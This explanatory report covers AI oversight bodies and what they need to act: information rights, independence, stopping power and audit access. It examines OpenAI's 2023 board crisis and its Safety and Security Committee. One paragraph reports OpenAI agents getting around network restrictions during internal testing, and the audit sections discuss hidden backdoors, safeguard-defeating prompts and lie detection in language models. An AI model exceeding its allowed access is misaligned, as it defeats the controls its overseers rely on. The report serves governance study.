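# Can AI safety boards and advisory councils oversee the systems they cover? Information, independence and the power to act

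## What an oversight body needs in order to act

An AI oversight body is a board, committee, trust, panel or council with formal responsibility for watching over an AI system or the organisation that develops it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee, whose members come from the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects some of the company's directors. The United States has set up federal boards, and the European Union has a scientific panel for general-purpose models. All of these bodies are based on the idea that someone other than the people building and selling a system should watch over it, but setting up a body does not guarantee that it can do so.

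*US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) found that just over half of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US firms, disclose board-level oversight of AI. Such oversight is weaker among AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers, and nine got 10% or less for board-level oversight of risk. In most cases the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead.

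A mandate only states what a body is for. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023, but he was back in the job within a week. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses "decoupling", a term from institutional theory, for structures that earn an organisation legitimacy without affecting its practice. A committee can therefore exist without influencing any decisions. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes something similar at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, where ethics review formally remains in place but loses influence over decisions as competition speeds up. The paper draws on company documents, public statements and reports, which can illustrate the pattern but not show how often it occurs.

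Rosenbacke and colleagues set a stricter test for control than having a mandate. Under their test, identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action in time to change the outcome, and they must be held accountable if they fail to do so.

### Four kinds of body

Most oversight bodies take one of four forms, and the form settles a good deal before the body has a single member.

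An advisory council can make recommendations, but the company is free to ignore them. The council's leverage is indirect. According to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), a catalogue of the options open to AI companies, members can publish their advice and hope for a public outcry, or resign publicly, and employees or shareholders may take up the cause.

A board committee is a group of directors to whom an organisation's full board has delegated a task, such as checking the accounts. Its members have real authority because the board can replace senior executives. They also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and with loyalty to the organisation. In an ordinary company, that loyalty largely means serving shareholders' interests, which can conflict with delaying a profitable product. Anthropic, among others, is therefore a public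 benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. PBC status gives directors a legal defence for putting safety ahead of revenue, but it doesn't specify how much weight safety should get.

A trust with voting shares oversees a company indirectly, by choosing some of the people who might decide whether to release a model. Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, so trustees who hold a special class of shares can choose part of the board, or even most of it, without having money at stake.

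A statutory agency gets its powers from legislation, so it can bind companies that never agreed to oversight. But it depends on a government, which can cut its funding or, where the law allows, dismiss its leaders. A federal board that exists to give advice is an advisory council rather than a statutory agency, whatever it is called.

Some bodies combine these forms. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, works through a separate legal entity, and a contract makes its decisions binding on the company. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board with binding decisions. They add that a company that defies the board becomes liable for breach of contract, but the board cannot make it comply.

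### The conditions for acting

An oversight body first needs information, because its members can't object to a test result they have never seen. It therefore needs an information right, an enforceable entitlement to access documents, test results, staff or models. Without one, members get what management chooses to send. Schuett and colleagues describe how, even without intending to mislead, a company can leave some things out, overemphasize others, send papers late, or bury important information in a long file. They recommend using several sources, including the internal audit team and a few trusted employees, and comparing what they provide.

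Independence is harder to define, because a body can be separate in one respect and dependent in another. NASA sets a demanding standard. Where a software fault could kill astronauts, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks the code. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same for AI, because a manager who wants the launch can pressure even a technically separate team if it reports to the same office. In short, they test for independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension.

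Stopping power is the authority to delay, block or withdraw a system, and it has to be usable as well as written down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse. FINMA used many of them and expressed concerns for years, but it never used the strongest one, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. They consider the power to stop a system unproven until someone has used or tested it.

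Discussions of AI governance use the word "removal" for two different things without distinguishing them. Removal power is the authority to dismiss the directors or executives who run the organisation under oversight. Removal protection limits when somebody can dismiss the oversight body's own members. A company's board of directors usually has broad power to remove executives but little protection from the shareholders who elect it. An advisory council whose members serve guaranteed terms has protection but cannot dismiss anyone.

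The standard form of protection is for-cause removal, which allows dismissal only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. US law long allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter for a different stated reason, that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The Supreme Court sided with him in June 2026 and held the protection unconstitutional (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). A private board can still write such a rule into its charter. Schuett and colleagues recommend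 that removing a member require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that a member's substantive decisions never count as such a reason.

Finally, an oversight body needs a budget and staff. A member who gives an hour or two a week cannot review a company's risk management, and outside help is expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous verification several million dollars a year. It describes all three estimates as very uncertain.

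Even an oversight body that meets all of these conditions may act too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got around network restrictions during internal training and testing. Engineers with full access saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July.

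### What different levels of access can reveal

The value of a right to information depends on the access it gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main levels of access to AI models. Black-box access lets an auditor send queries and read the answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine the system's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes internally while handling an input), and train it further. Forms of grey-box access, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible word, fall between these two. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results.

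An auditor who can only query a model can prove that a failure exists with one bad answer, but cannot prove that there are none, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and guessing tends to miss hidden triggers (backdoors) and prompts that defeat the model's safeguards.

An auditor with access to a model's internals does not have to guess which inputs will expose its flaws. Gradients show how small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad output, and an algorithm can use them to find inputs that produce one. Further training on a handful of examples can show whether a dangerous ability remains after safety training. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user. Querying a model may turn up cases of pandering to conservatives or liberals. If no classifier could tell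 from the model's internal state which of the two the user had claimed to be, that would be much stronger evidence against such pandering than a failure to find cases by querying. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are still immature.

An oversight body can learn from documents and staff what the company knew, which shortcuts it took, and what it did about its own bad results. Full access to the model's weights would not reveal any of this, but the body cannot test the model by attacking it if it only has files. It needs both kinds of access to judge the system and the people running it.

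Companies object that deep access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. In response, Casper and colleagues propose remote interfaces that run an auditor's tests without handing over the weights, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality terms like those that bind financial auditors. Cen and Alur (2024) defend query access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They regard it as the minimum for an informative audit and note that its results accurately reflect how the system behaves in use, regardless of its internal workings.

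Recent experiments suggest that the level of access an auditor needs depends on what it is looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They scored detection from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). In one task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.50 however many queries they made. Each further level of internal access improved detection, except for the middle layer. In another task, auditors had to detect lies told by four large language models. They scored slightly higher with 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer (0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts and no internal view (0.90), and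 seeing more layers added almost nothing. When the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries helped but internal access made little difference.

An oversight body can learn much of what it needs to know about discrimination by querying a system, but not about concealment. Even with full access and the most data, lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. Two of the three tasks used tiny artificial classifiers and the lies came from a benchmark, so the exact numbers will not carry over to a commercial system, but the drop is a reason not to assume that deep access guarantees detection.

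Evaluators also need enough time with a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time as three separate quantities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to the paper, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run the tests they already have and find the obvious problems, but cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

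Directors and trustees will seldom run any of these tests themselves, so their knowledge is subject to the same limits as the testers'. Brundage and colleagues describe those limits using four levels of assurance. At the lowest, a few weeks of queries and selected documents can expose glaring gaps, but the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and would miss deliberate concealment. The next level adds months of work, internal records and staff interviews. It can catch cherry-picked results and policies that nobody follows, but would still miss a secret training run. Only the two highest levels can reliably detect deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that these were not yet feasible. A board that reads "no evidence of dangerous capability" in a summary needs to know which level of assurance supports that finding. Casper and colleagues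 warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust.

### Designing a body, and why the parts interact

Schuett and colleagues describe five choices in setting up an ethics board: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making process and resources. Its responsibilities can include advising the directors, reviewing model releases or receiving reports from whistleblowers. They favour having a special committee pick the first members and letting the board choose their successors, since a company that fills every vacancy can steer the board over time. If the quorum (the minimum number of members who must be present for a vote) is too high, the board tends not to act, and a board that can meet only when the company asks is no use in an emergency. They also warn that a board can make things worse because other teams may check less carefully if they assume the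 board will do it.

Later work keeps most of that list but gives more weight to power and time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a team inside each leading developer, paid from a pool to which all the developers contribute, with a written path for escalating concerns and a deadline at each step. The person at the top would not report to the chief executive and could halt any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting agents operate outside a test environment. Schuett and colleagues had doubted that many companies would create a body strong enough to overrule them. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly concede this, since for now they ask developers only to publish who holds which power, with contracts and laws to follow. Neither paper compares working boards to see which design prevents more harm, and Rosenbacke and colleagues say that theory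 does not establish that their measures will work.

A small calculation shows why a body can look sound in every part and still fail. The numbers are invented, purely for illustration. Suppose an oversight body needs four things (information, independence, stopping power and enough staff), that each is in place with probability 0.8, and that they are independent of one another in the statistical sense. The chance that all four hold at once is

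0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4096,

or about 41%. To bring the combined figure up to 80%, each condition would have to hold about 95% of the time.

Real conditions are not independent, and this greatly affects the chance of having all four. If each still has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of having all four could be as high as 80%, if they are always met or fail together. It could be as low as 20%, if no two ever fail at the same time, because one of the four would then fail in 80% of cases.

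If the same managers choose a body's members, pay them and decide which papers they see, the body can lose its information, budget and independence in a single quarrel. Powers can also strengthen each other. A request for documents gets a quicker reply when an executive could lose their job for refusing it. Schuett and colleagues describe a trade-off between bodies inside and outside the company. Insiders hear more and understand how the company works, but management can disband them, while outsiders are better protected but see less. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that even a well-protected supervisor may depend on the company for information, access and expertise. Counting how many conditions a body meets is therefore of little use without checking where each one comes from and who could take it away.

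Six questions get at this, and they apply to a committee of directors as well as to a federal board:

1. What is its mandate? The charter, statute or contract should say which systems and decisions it covers.
2. What can it see? An enforceable right to documents, staff and models counts for more than a regular briefing.
3. Who appoints and dismisses its members, and on what grounds?
4. Who pays for it, and can the payer cut the money off after an unwelcome decision?
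5. What can it force? It may be able to stop a release, dismiss an executive or compel disclosure, or it may only be able to give advice.
6. What has it done? A count of blocked releases is a poor measure, because frequent stops can come from a vigilant body or from careless work further up the line. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather know how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.

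## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

When Sam Altman returned to OpenAI within a week of his dismissal in November 2023, three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board of its nonprofit parent. Few oversight bodies have a stronger formal power than this board's power to dismiss the chief executive, so the episode is a good test of how much a board can achieve by using it.

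Much of the evidence became public only in 2026, at the trial of *Musk v. Altman* in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves. Former directors and executives testified about the events of 2023, several of them in recorded depositions.

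### The board and its powers

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power. Altman explained the structure to the US Senate in 2023. The subsidiary could make a profit but remained subject to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities) benefits all of humanity. Legal commitments capped the profit that investors and employees could take, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Most of the nonprofit's directors were independent, and those directors held no shares.

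The cap was loose. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that, under the terms that applied in 2023, Microsoft's target return on its $13 billion was $92 billion. From 2025, the unpaid target would grow by 20% a year, enough to double it in under four years. OpenAI would have to pay out $275 billion in such targets before the nonprofit received the remaining profit.

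David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe loyalty to its mission. He said the directors may dismiss a chief executive if they decide that he or she is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI's directors therefore had no shareholders who could vote them out and did not have to weigh safety against a duty to make money for investors.

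Before the dismissal the board had six members. Altman, Brockman (who chaired it) and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. The three independent members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Removing Altman required the votes of all four directors other than Altman and Brockman. Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his October 2025 testimony. He had thought it unfeasible until several directors left in quick succession and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The board therefore could not use its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, until those directors had left.

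Directors could also force one another off the board. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. No outsider could dismiss Toner, but her colleagues might have forced her out before she could vote on Altman.

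### What the directors said they had not been told

McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. She said that by late 2023 the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Their specific complaints vary in seriousness and in how much evidence supports them.

The best-known complaint concerns the launch of ChatGPT, which Toner testified she learned about from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being informed. This is weak evidence of deceit, since failing to mention a launch is different from lying about it. But it does suggest that OpenAI had no working procedure for telling the board about releases in advance,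 and the directors could hardly object to a product that the public had seen first.

Toner described two further problems in a 2024 podcast, which Fortune (2024) covered. She said Altman presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI but had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. A person can own a fund on paper without profiting from it, but directors cannot check whether this is the case if they do not know about the arrangement. Toner also said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on several occasions, which made it basically impossible for the directors to know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

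The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed new models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had approved the model. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft at first denied the test, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The incident was one of the red flags behind Altman's dismissal, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

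A second dispute concerned a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". If her account is right, the safety board could review only the models that management sent to it, a weakness that its members' expertise could not fix.

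The directors learned of this dispute from a 52-page memo by Sutskever, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The three independent directors had asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots, most or all of which came from Murati. He sent the memo only to those three, using a disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

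Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever weakened part of his own case. The memo had a section on the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, which involved the opinion of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, but Sutskever had never asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, and he realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He said he had not changed his view of the facts but had learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo named people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever did not recall discussing such interviews with the directors.

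Unlike the memo, Murati's later testimony is firsthand evidence of what Altman told her, but it doesn't establish whether anyone released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released it without a review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. Schizer said that, on that assumption, a board could not accept the conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

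### Altman's account and the WilmerHale review

Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to California Insider. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he told the jury miscommunication and a breakdown in trust led to his dismissal. He also said he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stepped back from decisions where appropriate.

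OpenAI relies mainly on a review of the dismissal by the law firm WilmerHale. A committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the firm in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself.

Some of those findings favour the old board. The lawyers concluded that its public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons, and that it had acted within its broad discretion. Taylor told reporters that the review found the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). But the lawyers also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had rushed the decision. The directors had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. They had expected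 the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

That last finding is narrower than it may sound. The lawyers agreed that the old board had acted within its powers when it dismissed Altman, and the board did not need to show that it had to dismiss him. The published summary gives little evidence on whether the decision was wise.

The lawyers also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". OpenAI cited the review in reply to Toner in 2024 and said it was disappointed that she kept raising the subject. The finding seems to conflict with the reports about the India test, and with court testimony that directors had cited safety protocols among their reasons. They may be compatible, because a director can believe a product is safe and still object to false information about how the company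 checked it. Toner's complaint about safety processes was an objection of this kind. False information about safety checks is a serious problem for an oversight body even when no product has caused harm, because the body relies on the same kind of information to judge the next product.

One limitation of the review is that Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, were recommending whether to endorse that settlement. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence, though he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself. Without the full report, outsiders cannot compare the findings with the evidence.

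### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. The only reason the directors gave was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman was to step down as chair but keep his job and report to her, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports of three more departures, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

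The directors did not warn Microsoft before they dismissed Altman. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he could not get clear answers from them about their decision, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. By Saturday 18 November, Microsoft's lawyers were drafting papers for a new company for Altman's team. Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who left. He said he expected many staff to quit and did not want them to start a separate company or join a competitor.

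OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He thought that could be true in extreme circumstances, but he did not think it was true in this case.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

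Murati, the interim chief executive, had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but then moved to rehire him (Fortune, 2023). The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, an executive from outside the company. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). Sutskever also signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

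On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman and Brockman back. Altman had made it a condition that the old directors leave and that a new board be "stable" and willing to work with him. Toner and McCauley resigned and Sutskever lost his seat, which left D'Angelo as the only remaining director who had voted for the dismissal. Taylor became chair and Summers joined. Altman did not regain his own seat until March 2024, when the board also elected three new members.

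Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. He had mostly proposed general business leaders because, he said, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors had technically appointed their successors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced.

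### Did the board lack power, or misuse it?

One explanation for the reversal is that the board never had the power its legal documents described. Directors can dismiss an executive, but they cannot make employees work for the successor or an investor keep supporting the company. An employee who resigns in protest normally gives up a salary and may achieve nothing. Microsoft's offer removed much of that risk, because employees could leave together and keep working for Altman. Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave, gave Altman more leverage, and "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

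A simple model shows why even directors with no money at stake might give in. The values are invented. Suppose the directors consider OpenAI worth 100 to the mission with its staff and a chief executive they trust, 60 with Altman back in charge, and nothing if the staff leave. If p is the probability of a walkout, standing firm has an expected value of

100 × (1 − p),

which is more than 60 only if p is below 40%. Now suppose that the departing staff would continue the same work at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control, and that the directors count this as a loss of 50. Standing firm is then worth 100 × (1 − p) − 50 × p, and the walkout risk they can accept falls to about 27%. An offer like Microsoft's therefore weakens a board twice, by making a walkout more likely and by making its consequences worse.

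The model also helps explain the disagreement between Toner and Sutskever. If the end of OpenAI would serve the mission at least as well as Altman's return, the directors should stand firm no matter how likely a walkout is. Toner's reported remark suggests that she took this possibility seriously, but Sutskever did not, and he changed sides.

Microsoft was also better prepared than the nonprofit for a collapse of OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had a stake in the AI under development. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion article in Scientific American, overstated the evidence when it concluded that investors and Microsoft controlled the company whatever its legal structure. McCauley testified that Nadella seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, but Nadella denied demanding Altman's return, according to People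 Matters. The directors still held their legal power when they agreed, under pressure, to give it up in the settlement.

The other explanation is that the board had enough power and used it badly. The only reason the directors gave was a lack of candour, and they offered nothing that an employee or investor could check. Nadella said the explanation was not enough for a company so deeply invested in OpenAI, and he called the board's handling of the crisis "amateur city". Sutskever described the process as rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The board also appointed an interim chief executive who soon tried to reverse its decision, which suggests it had not secured her support for anything beyond the dismissal.

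Both explanations concern the probability of a walkout in the model. Microsoft's offer raised it, and a convincing public case might have lowered it, though nobody can say by how much. Within a day of the announcement, Microsoft started preparing to hire Altman's team, so the directors had very little time to persuade anyone. But Nadella was asking them for reasons, so at least one of the people whose support they needed was open to hearing their case.

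Publishing the memo might not have helped. Its evidence came largely from Murati, who was now running the company, and much of it was unverified. Employees might have asked about GPT-4 Turbo and discovered that the memo's author had never spoken to Kwon. A proper inquiry beforehand would have produced a stronger case, but interviewing executives might have alerted Altman. All four directors had to vote for the dismissal, and there had already been talk of asking one of them, Toner, to leave. Secrecy made the vote possible, but it meant that almost nobody outside the board was ready to defend the dismissal.

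The evidence best fits a combination of the two explanations. Employees and investors can nullify a board's formal power to remove a chief executive, because the company depends on their work and money. This would have constrained even a skilful board. OpenAI's directors made their position worse by acting without testing their evidence, securing a committed successor or preparing their main investor. Had they done all three, they might still have lost, but they would have had some allies when Nadella made his offer. Employees could walk out just as easily under a different design, such as Anthropic's, in which a trust elects directors.

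### The verdict and the board since

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The case ended before the jurors could weigh its merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever gave sworn testimony, but no court has found that Altman misled the board or cleared him of doing so. After the verdict, Musk's lead counsel, Marc Toberoff, signalled an appeal.

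Musk's suit could have changed OpenAI's governance. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit business. A judge could have enforced Altman's removal, which the old board failed to do. The court dismissed the claims, which left the power to remove him with the nonprofit's directors.

OpenAI restructured in 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the for-profit company but owns 26% of it, while Microsoft owns 27%. Altman sits on the foundation's board and runs the company it oversees. At the trial, Molo asked him whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question for some time before answering, "I have no present intent of doing so." By then, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the for-profit company's board. The eighth, Zico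 Kolter, chairs the safety committee that OpenAI created in 2024.

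## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee can delay or halt the release of an AI model. This is a milder power than firing the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023, and a late launch gives employees and investors much less reason to revolt. The SSC might therefore succeed where the old board failed, if its members learn of problems in time and are free to object.

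### From advice to a power of delay

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return, to make recommendations on safety and security. Bret Taylor chaired it and led it with three other directors, Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (OpenAI 2024). Five employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science, so six of the nine original members worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. The full board was free to reject the committee's advice.

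The members spent their first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety procedures, and their recommendations included making the committee more independent. The board agreed in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members, without Altman or the five employees. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it would keep receiving reports on models after release.

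The committee also gained the authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But it shared oversight of launches "with the full board", which included Altman. The announcement left open what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the other directors did not.

### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 turned this internal arrangement into a promise to two state governments. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and OpenAI needed both offices to accept its plan for a public benefit corporation. Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general eventually accepted a plan that kept the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in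 control.

Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation controls the company through a special class of shares. While it holds these shares, it has the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that right as sole. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal and AI policy advocates who criticised the restructuring, calls the right of removal non-exclusive in its *November update*. The foundation's board may also choose to give up the special shares.

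Paragraph 7 requires the foundation's written approval for six kinds of change. For example, the company needs approval to alter its stated mission, to sell material assets and, in most cases, to issue new shares that carry a vote in board elections.

Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors and the members of the SSC to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance the two. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a director who wants an early launch for commercial reasons can usually argue that it also serves the mission.

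Paragraphs 9 and 11 give the SSC its own powers. It remains a committee of the foundation and oversees safety and security in "model development and deployment". The company and the foundation must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the risk is below the threshold at which OpenAI's own rules would block a release. This power is valuable because a company that writes its own thresholds can set them too high.

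Paragraph 10 keeps the chair off the company's board but lets him attend all meetings of the board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about AI safety and security.

Under paragraph 13, the company must give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, models, research access and other support that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

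Two further clauses concern independence. Within a year, at least one foundation director besides the SSC's chair must serve only on the foundation's board (paragraph 14). Most of the company's directors must be independent, which rules out employees, managers and anyone with a relationship that could compromise their judgement (paragraph 15). The company's board decides which directors qualify as independent.

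*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter told the Associated Press the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The main change is that someone outside OpenAI can now enforce them. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the written consent of California's attorney general. It must also notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025), Rob Bonta described the result as concessions that would ensure "safety will be prioritized".

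### What the agreements leave out

The California memorandum protects the committee's authority but not its members. It names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring, but it doesn't give him or the other members fixed terms, limit the grounds for replacing them or require OpenAI to notify the attorney general if they leave. The SSC is a committee of the foundation's board, which presumably decides who sits on it. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The foundation's board could replace a difficult chair with a more accommodating one without changing the committee's formal authority, provided the new chair stayed off the company's board. Such a move is plausible at OpenAI, where Altman and Sutskever discussed in 2023 whether Helen Toner should leave the board.

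The chair's right to information is also weaker than it looks, because it mostly depends on what the company's board receives. If managers don't tell the board about a failed test, paragraph 10 doesn't entitle Kolter to be told about it. Paragraph 13 could help, since it entitles the foundation to reasonable access to the company's employees and models. But that right belongs to the foundation, not to the committee or its chair, and someone would have to know enough to request access.

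OpenAI has not published the documents behind these clauses: the September 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority, the contract containing the approval right, and the agreement on staff and resources. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, so at least one outside authority can check it. Other outsiders don't know whether the company must ask for approval before it acts or may go ahead until the committee objects. Under the memorandum, the approval right should be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but OpenAI has never described that practice in any detail.

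### Who sits on both boards

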